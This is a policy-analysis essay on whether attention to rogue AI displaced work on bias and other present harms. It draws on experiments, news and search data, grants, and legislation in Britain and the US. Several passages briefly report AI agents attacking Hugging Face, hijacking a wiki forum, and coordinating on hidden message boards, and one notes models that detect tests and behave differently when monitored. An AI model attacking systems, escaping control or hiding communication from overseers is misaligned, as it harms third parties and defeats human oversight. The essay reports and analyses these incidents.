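The United States announced an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. The institute depended heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wanted to secure the institute's future by writing it into law.

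In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, in new instructions to the institute's outside researchers, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to check foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors, and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

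Lutnick's list left out both loss of control and discrimination. The administration brought back part of the work on loss of control in July, when its AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability (how models work inside) and on ways to control AI systems. In the same plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. The administration disliked talk of AI safety but could still use research on controlling AI, especially in defence, while it treated fairness as an opponent's cause.

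Not all institutes elsewhere followed the British and American ones. Singapore's technology regulator, which works with that country's institute, ran an exercise in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural stereotypes. India's government set up its institute in 2025 as a network of universities, and its wider AI programme funds work on reducing bias. Belonging to the same international network as the British and American institutes evidently does not prevent a government from funding research on fairness. The network did adopt its two larger members' vocabulary in late 2025, when it replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science".

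### Why bias went and loss of control stayed

Britain's turn towards national security and economic growth is a better explanation than fear of rogue AI for why its institute dropped bias. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, delivered on the day the institute was renamed, Kyle did not appeal to that fear. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised new jobs, growth and a smaller state. He treated security as a condition for that growth, because people would not adopt a technology they thought dangerous. The renaming came less than a month after Trump took office, in the same week that Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris statement.

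That alarm later became British policy. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work on more powerful systems. The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a principle that the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls on all nations to adopt. By then bias had been outside the institute's remit for 21 months.

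Critics can reply that the earlier focus on frontier models made the later cut easier. The government built the institute from a team that tested them, and told it to avoid work that others were doing. Its managers then ranked risks by how severe they could be. By the time Kyle spoke, bias was no longer a listed priority, so he could drop it without visibly closing anything. A body founded to study AI's effects on workers and borrowers would have been much harder to turn into a security institute.

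This argument has some merit, but the American case limits it. NIST had worked on bias in AI for years before it had a safety institute, and in 2022 it published a long guide to identifying and managing it. The Trump administration targeted NIST's fairness work anyway. A government determined to drop the subject can do so even at an institution that has long studied it, though it may have to do so more openly.

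Records of how the British institute moved staff between projects in 2024 would help show how much concern about rogue models contributed to the narrowing of its agenda. The institute has described only one change in its societal impacts team's work, a shift towards crime and social unrest.

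## Does attention to rogue AI reduce attention to other harms?

In experiments, warnings about existential risk do not reliably make people worry less about AI's present harms. Data on news coverage, web searches and grants support a similar conclusion, though less strongly. There is much less evidence about legislatures, where time is scarcest, and almost none about harms that few people have heard of, such as correlated error.

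### Three experiments with 10,800 people

If rogue AI distracts people from other harms, reading about it should make them worry less about, say, biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

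In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In May they rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in June they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings.

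| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
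| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few effects will look real by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also increases, although only the February one is statistically convincing. Warnings about extinction may therefore make people slightly more worried about AI in general, but the evidence is weak.

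The May experiment is the most useful to critics. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is plausible, because losing a job may seem minor to someone who has just read about extinction. But it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June estimate has an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. However, half of the May participants were British, and the June experiment did not include Britain.

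Regardless of what they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that existential harms include human extinction. Many may have rated bias and job losses near the top of the scale, leaving little room to rate extinction higher.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which frightening headlines make people worry less about other harms. They are much weaker evidence about policy, because a participant can give the highest rating to both extinction and biased hiring software, but a committee with limited time has to choose. Participants also answered after a single brief exposure, whereas officials have heard about existential risk for years.

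The control group read nothing, so the experiments measure the effect of adding existential headlines to what people already know. Newspapers might instead replace a story about bias with one about extinction, and their readers would then never learn about the bias. Comparing the people who read about existential threats with those who read about immediate harms would come closer to measuring the effect of that replacement.

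The immediate harms were also familiar, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Concern about these could hold steady even if nobody considered less familiar harms, such as ten lenders using the same credit model or a ministry losing the ability to check its software.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. An online essay, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and treats the experiments as a refutation of the distraction claim. A research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is closer to the evidence, concluding that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and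 expertise.

### Which warnings make people act

Public concern affects policy mainly when people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

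Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth of six.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four believe that existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail. But they were promoting a strategy in which campaigners begin with everyday harms, in the hope that the resulting laws, such as requirements for testing and independent audits, will also help prevent catastrophes. The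 test supports this strategy, and they chose the messages it used.

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could substantially lower the theme's average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The test is also unsuitable for measuring crowding out because it forces respondents to choose between themes. They had to pick the most compelling of four messages, whereas in real life they could sign petitions on two issues.

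If existential risk moves the public so little, popular pressure probably does not explain why Britain chose it for the Bletchley summit. Scientists, company executives and officials had more to do with it. Surveys of the public may therefore be the wrong place to look for displacement, since the people who set the summit's agenda could have been distracted even if ordinary people were not.

Trippenbach and colleagues also report an earlier Seismic survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Most of the competition for their attention therefore came from issues outside AI.

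### What newspapers covered

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the months in 2023 when warnings about extinction first became big news. They found 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI and used a language model to sort the effects into categories.

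| Type of risk | Share of these articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can report several risks. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Economic risks appeared in about 25%. These figures make it hard to argue that rogue AI dominated news coverage as a whole.

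An average over nearly three years could still hide a temporary displacement, for example if stories about bias dipped in May 2023 and recovered by the autumn. A global average can also hide differences between countries, and a later study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that coverage of most AI risks varies by country. Paywalls and missing pages also meant that Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted.

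A more serious gap for the critics' argument is that Allaham and colleagues left out risks to social structure and the distribution of power, because the language model was bad at recognising them. The study therefore provides no estimate for one of the subjects that critics most often say the media neglects. Readers may also find these harms hard to notice in an article.

A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), does look at change over time. Of 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers before late October 2023, it classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or hypothetical risks, and 32 as not mainly about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but pieces on short-term risks increased more. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces, none of which concerned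 long-term risk.

One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written one of the articles, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A colleague classified it to avoid a conflict of interest. Judging by its title, the article made the distraction argument, but it also illustrates how fear of rogue AI can draw attention to other harms. People who think the fear is exaggerated write articles to say so, and use them to describe the problems they consider more urgent.

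### Searches and grants in 2023

The spring of 2023 was an early natural test of whether attention to rogue AI distracts people from other harms. In March an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and in May Geoffrey Hinton left Google and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after these events than between ChatGPT's launch and the spring. They should have fallen if the events had distracted people from those harms.

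ChatGPT could explain both increases, since it made people curious about AI in general. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* similarly proposes that ChatGPT brought interest and investment, and that the resulting rush to build AI made people worry about existential risk.

A regression on Google search data from January 2022 onwards controls for general interest in AI to separate these effects. For most topics, including algorithmic bias, the remaining link with searches about existential risk could not be distinguished from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright fell by the same amount, and those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of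 search, which is unlikely, so these small positive and negative links are weak evidence of either effect.

Later search data suggest that existential risk never held much of the public's attention. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement but stayed very low overall, and the intergovernmental summit at Bletchley barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicide and AI after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

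Grants are a better test of whether attention to existential risk took resources from other work. In 2023, some of the best-known American groups working on present harms received larger grants than before. The table compares grants from the same foundation to the same group in 2021 and 2023.

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000, then $443,000 |
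| Ford, to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000, then $550,000 |
| MacArthur, to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000, then $175,000 |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the burst of publicity about extinction. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but gave no timetable. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned in October that attention to hypothetical dangers shifts resources away from existing harms, although her own group's funding had increased two months earlier.

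Her warning could still be right about less famous groups. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so a change of priorities in spring 2023 might not have affected payments until 2024 or later. It is also hard to infer much about rejected applicants from three successful groups. Private grants don't show what governments did either, and Britain's fund for reducing bias was tiny compared with the budget of its AI Safety Institute.

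### What members of parliament talk about

The best recent evidence from legislatures is about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They searched in many languages for speeches about AI and work, then used a language model to classify how each speaker described AI's effects on work and what the speaker wanted to do about them.

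Attention to AI and work rose over these years, but even in 2026 the topic appeared in less than 1% of speeches. Of the proposed responses, 55% involved encouraging or investing in AI, 22% regulation and restriction, 21% training, and only 2% compensation for workers. Radical left parties were the most likely to want restrictions, while conservatives and liberals mostly saw AI as an opportunity. So did the radical right, although workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it.

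Attention to work grew during the same years as attention to rogue AI, so these results are evidence against complete displacement. Partial displacement is still possible, because Chueri and Törnberg did not measure speeches about loss of control, and members might have talked about work even more without the attention to rogue AI. When members discussed AI and work, however, they mostly talked about adopting the technology faster, much as governments did at the later summits.

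### Autumn 2026 as a rough test

Rogue AI was prominent in the news in the second half of 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many people called the incident a "warning shot". In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported on another incident. The White House Accord followed at the end of that month. Establishing whether these stories dominated the news would require a count of articles.

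Two concerns other than rogue AI produced some of their most visible results so far. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, these concerns should have faded. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot could reinforce delusions and encourage users to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans.

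On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The approved measures included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water and electricity use, noise, land use, and pressure on local grids. These problems can arise without rogue AI. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centres central to his campaign.

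The lawsuits also suggest that one AI danger can help people make a case about another. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions hacking agents, harm to children and the deception of adults in the same headline. A lawyer trying to show that a company is careless can use both an escaped agent and a dangerous conversation with a teenager as evidence.

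But both campaigns also had causes unrelated to rogue AI. Organisers usually need months to put a measure on the ballot, and attorneys general need time to prepare a case, so much of this work may have begun before the Hugging Face break-in became known. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits came after an $18 billion settlement in which the social media company Meta resolved claims about children's safety. That settlement gave states a good reason to pursue chatbot companies whether or not rogue agents were in the news. It is also impossible to know how large either campaign would have been in a year with less news about rogue agents.

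The autumn's events therefore count against the idea that attention is strictly zero-sum, so that every gain for one AI danger is an equal loss for the others. They are compatible with a weaker form of crowding out. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours on AI one year, six of them on discrimination, and 40 hours the next year, 12 of them on discrimination. Discrimination gets twice as much time, but its share falls from 60% to 30%. A defender of the attention to rogue AI would point to the six extra hours for discrimination, and a critic would reply that discrimination deserved more of the other 24 extra hours.

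The autumn is even less informative about harms that people cannot easily see. Residents can see a data centre in their town, and a grieving parent can describe what a chatbot told her child. In both cases there is also a company to oppose or sue, which is usually not true of correlated error or accumulated delegation. People in Ohio could not have voted on whether ten lenders should use the same credit model, because almost none of them would have known that the lenders did.

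Several visible concerns can therefore gain attention at the same time while less visible ones get none. Attention to rogue AI might be partly responsible for this neglect, but so might attention to data centres and child safety, which also take up hearing time and news space. Or correlated error might have been ignored anyway because it is so hard to notice.

### How to measure displacement in a legislature

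A better study would measure how legislators spend their limited time. Chueri and Törnberg's collection of speeches would be a good starting point, but a speech takes little effort, and a member can mention bias in one sentence before spending half an hour on rogue agents. Researchers should also record minutes of committee hearings, lists of witnesses, and the amendments that members propose and adopt. They would need records from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to see what each legislature was doing before interest in AI surged.

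People would then classify each passage by the harm or harms it describes. Software could classify most of the passages if people checked its results separately for each category. Keyword searches would miss many discussions of correlated error, because a member might complain that "every bank buys from the same supplier" without mentioning AI models.

Next, researchers need an event that suddenly raised interest in rogue AI, such as OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026. They could compare committees whose members saw heavy coverage of the event in their local press with committees whose members saw little. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

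| Average minutes per month | Heavy coverage, before | Heavy coverage, after | Light coverage, before | Light coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 10 | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| Discrimination by AI | 60 | 50 | 60 | 65 |

Time on rogue AI rose by 35 minutes with heavy coverage and by 5 minutes with light coverage, so heavier coverage added 30 minutes. Time on discrimination fell by 10 minutes with heavy coverage and rose by 5 with light coverage, so heavier coverage reduced it by 15 minutes. The displacement rate is 15 divided by 30, or 0.5, meaning that half of the extra time for rogue AI came from discrimination. A rate of 1 would fully confirm the critics' claim, a rate of 0 would mean no displacement, and a negative rate would mean that attention to rogue AI had increased attention to discrimination.

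This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so researchers should check that the groups followed similar trends in the preceding months. They should also record time spent on subjects other than AI. If the remaining 15 minutes came from housing or pensions, rogue AI would have displaced those subjects rather than another AI harm. Publishing the plan in advance, as Hoes and Gilardi did, would make it harder for researchers to pick whichever harm happened to decline.

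Even this design could not detect the displacement of correlated error if legislators spent no time on it to begin with, because that time could not fall any further. Researchers would have to look for failed attempts to raise it, such as witnesses whom a committee decided not to invite or clauses dropped from a draft. Researchers can trace changes to the EU's Code of Practice because its drafters published each version, including the one from December 2024 that mentioned single points of failure. Most legislatures do not publish their early drafts, so researchers would need to interview the staff who wrote them.

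## Did the focus on loss of control open space for a wider agenda?

Defenders of the focus on loss of control think it made room for other concerns rather than crowding them out. The evidence partly supports this. Some people who started from the fear of rogue AI have since taken up slower, more ordinary ways of losing control, and unions now campaign alongside groups that warn of extinction. But laws written for rogue models have hardly been extended to other harms, and much of the wider agenda predates the fear of rogue AI.

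### What the argument has to show

The argument is that political leaders respond to an alarming, easily described danger by founding institutions and imposing legal duties, and that other people later use these against harms that would never have won the leaders' attention by themselves.

To support the first step, defenders need evidence that leaders acted because of the danger. Rishi Sunak provided it when he justified the Bletchley summit's focus by pointing to how bad the outcome could be.

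The second step is harder to support because it requires a reason to think the institutions would not otherwise exist. ChatGPT came out a year before the summit and gave governments many reasons to set up some kind of AI body. In Europe, contrary to the argument, the wider agenda came first. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included rules on hiring and credit, and legislators later added the duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

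The third step requires that someone used an institution's staff, money or legal powers to address a harm it was not founded to address. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with its grants for systemic safety, but it also dropped bias as a research subject, which it was founded to study. Defenders who count the subjects an institution adds should subtract the ones it drops.

### A wider meaning of "control"

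The idea that people could lose control by handing it over to AI appeared early in official papers. The British discussion paper for the Bletchley summit raised it more than a year before "Gradual Disempowerment" was published. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also mentions this passive form, but does not cover it in its chapter on loss of control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers, governments and companies use the term "loss of control" and finds that most mean losing control of an AI system. Meta's safety policy, for example, lists abilities such as detecting a test or behaving differently when monitored. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is before discussing its loss.

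Under their own definition, people are in control if they can "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. This does not require control over any machine. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, so power over the crop is not enough. The aim is to shift attention from "what AI can do, to what humans want to keep doing".

Chin and colleagues name four things that control requires. The table pairs each with a hypothetical failure in which no AI system turns against anyone.

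| Requirement | Example of how people could lose it |
|---|---|
| The ability to set goals and change them | A ministry cannot introduce a new benefit because its supplier's software handles only the old ones |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Ten lenders each check their own error rate, and nobody notices that all ten refuse the same people |
| Enough capacity to deal with disturbances, or "requisite variety" | A hospital's diagnostic model goes down, and too few doctors can read scans without it |
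| Parts whose goals fit together | Managers reward a claims team for speed while the insurer needs accurate decisions |

On this account, disruption is enough for people to lose control, even if AI gains none. Whether control has been lost also depends on which person or group is considered, and at what level. The ten lenders may fully control their lending while the applicants have lost control over whether they can borrow. A hospital might lose control of one department's schedule and still treat its patients.

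This paper is good evidence that work on loss of control can widen. Chiodo belongs to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the framework covers cases that Bletchley's critics would recognise. But Chin and colleagues also take much of the theory from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things, and from research on how managers steer organisations, two fields that existed long before the first AI summit.

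The obvious objection is that the term now covers too much. The international report's definition counts control as lost only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Chin and colleagues allow for "varying degrees" of loss and accept that such scenarios "have existed for a long time", so a billing error that a company can fix within days might count as a small loss of control. If a legislature adopted this broader meaning, developers could not tell which failures the law required them to prevent. People who fear an AI takeover might add that the phrase sounds less urgent if it also describes temporary problems at an insurer.

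The distinction between levels partly answers this, because it separates losing control of a schedule from losing control of a health service. Chin and colleagues also present their framework as an aid to other approaches, not a replacement. A statute would still need a threshold, such as how long an organisation would take to run a service without its AI supplier. That threshold would exclude the billing error but include the ministry that can no longer do its own work.

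### Unions beside extinction campaigners

The American union federation AFL-CIO signed the open letter to Sunak before Bletchley, and its Tech Institute later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it, along with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which all campaign on extreme risks. Other endorsers include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and CAIDP, a critic of the EU's Code of Practice.

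Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had described such an alliance at Bletchley. The list of endorsers suggests he was early but roughly right. However, an endorsement requires little of an organisation and does not show what it would give up for its new partners when negotiating a bill.

The alliance became more visible in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, spoke on the 15th at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he attended an AI conference that week alongside Republicans such as former White House adviser Steve Bannon.

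Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar had already announced a plan to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's bill, published on 23 September, is the clearest test of whether such a broad coalition produces a broad law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with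 at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before release. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

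The official summary does not mention workers or who owns AI companies. Concentrated power does appear in the rhetoric. In his office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But the provisions listed there are about dangerous systems, a regulator to watch for them and penalties for building them. The second definition also uses the word "disempowerment" in a different sense from Kulveit and colleagues. A model that people gradually come to depend on does not have to plan anything, so it would not qualify on that ground.

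A ban could still protect workers indirectly, because a system that matches people at most tasks is also the most likely to replace them. But it would not help the freelance writers who lost work to the first version of ChatGPT. A Department of Artificial Intelligence might eventually attach conditions about jobs to its charters, as the political-space argument would predict. However, its tasks in the summary are to monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

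Sanders's own wider proposals came first. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress required the government to review AI products before release, so that they did not threaten "working families, privacy and civil rights, and the future of humanity". Congress would also have to pass laws to prevent job displacement, share the companies' wealth with the public and let communities reject a data centre. In June he proposed a fund to give the public half of the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

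The March bill fits the political-space argument in one respect, because Sanders used warnings about extinction and loss of control to justify conditions that are mostly economic and environmental. The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity, and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which mentioned lost jobs and propaganda as well as loss of control. Yet six of the ten statements at the head of the findings are about machines taking over people's work, so Sanders could have argued for the bill without the warnings about extinction.

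The dates also count against any simple claim that the focus on loss of control widened or narrowed the agenda. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, after both broad bills, so it cannot have prompted them. The September bill came after the break-in and is narrower, which a critic might call crowding out. But Sanders may have put different subjects in different bills, as legislators often do, and the September announcement does not withdraw the earlier ones. According to Fortune, the ban is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

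Left-wing magazines also moved towards the fear of rogue AI that month. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, written for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can expect more. Futrelle listed attacks by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Phillips made a similar case in Jacobin but quoted others on the left who were unconvinced. The British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", and the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI would kill everyone.

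These articles show that more people take loss of control seriously, but that does not mean governments take more harms seriously. If unions and socialists join a campaign against superintelligence and the resulting bill deals only with superintelligence, the coalition has grown without widening the agenda. The bill also did not win over everyone on the safety side. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for acting but wanted "a more measured approach".

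### Could the legal tools serve other purposes?

Laws passed after a catastrophe can help with chronic harms. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies that also required companies to report their routine toxic releases each year. Neighbours and journalists could then see pollution that no single accident would have revealed. However, Congress wrote the routine reports into the law from the start rather than leaving a regulator to extend the emergency rules later.

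American frontier-model laws lack a similar provision for ordinary harms. For a reporting law to detect ten lenders making the same mistake, a legislature would have to change who reports as well as what they report. SB 53 puts the duty to report on developers, but the lenders have the records of whom they refused. Each lender would have to report its refusals and the model behind them to one office, which would compare the reports. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines an incident more broadly, but Congress has not passed it.

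EU law already goes further. Its duty to report serious incidents with frontier models also covers breaches of fundamental rights law. As with the American chemicals law, legislators wrote this into the original act, so the example shows that one tool can serve both purposes, but not that attention to rogue AI led anyone to widen the tool's scope.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 look easier to adapt. Once auditors have access to a company and know how it works, legislators could also have them check how many banks or hospitals depend on one model and whether the developer would notice a fault that affected them all. Adding these questions would cost much less than creating a separate audit system. Under the current law, though, the auditor's job is to check how the developer handles catastrophic risk.

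SB 53's whistleblower protection is also tied to catastrophic risk. It covers employees who work on critical safety risks and report either a serious danger of that kind or a breach of the act. An engineer who found that a model gave worse credit assessments to some applicants would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of other illegal conduct. A legislature could extend the act's protection to such reports by changing a definition.

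Of these laws, only SB 53 is in force, so there has been little time to put them to wider use. The summer's alarm has so far had a more direct effect on timing. Fortune reports that in September Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

Voluntary investigations may be easier to copy than legal duties. Futrelle describes a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack, written by independent researchers whom OpenAI had brought in. They found that about 1,200 agents had taken part and had left tens of thousands of messages on hidden message boards. An outside team with the same kind of access could have traced which sources the chatbot combined in the false report on the Chinese ship, what the analyst checked, and who saw the report before the boarding party got ready. Those findings would help any organisation that passes AI-written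 reports up a chain of command.

### Critics who saw a distraction

Many critics remained unconvinced that autumn. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, published in October, Grossman (2026) accepted that existential risk deserves some attention but argued that a fixation on apocalypse ignores harms from AI that people already use. These harms often happen because people overrate what the technology can do. He blamed overreliance on AI targeting for the American bombing of an elementary school in Iran, which killed more than 100 children. He also cited the allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used a model with a very high error rate to deny claims. Lennard had complained in September that the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and "AI war machines".

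Grossman's examples are close to passive loss of control, because in both he describes people letting a system make a decision they should have made themselves. Chin and colleagues would probably include both in their framework, but they disagree with Grossman about whether the language of catastrophe helps. He thinks society already has proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that apocalyptic fantasies are useful to anyone who doesn't want to apply them. On that view, describing a familiar problem as loss of control could delay a familiar remedy, such as a rule that a doctor must review a refused claim, even though that rule doesn't depend on a theory of control.

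At a keynote reported in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, an audience member objected that the immediate risks raised by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, such as addiction to chatbots, were already well known. She replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction". If she is right, a debate can expand to include a second dramatic danger and still leave out less dramatic ones. Job losses did well in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues and are in Sanders's broader bills, but correlated error has no comparable support.

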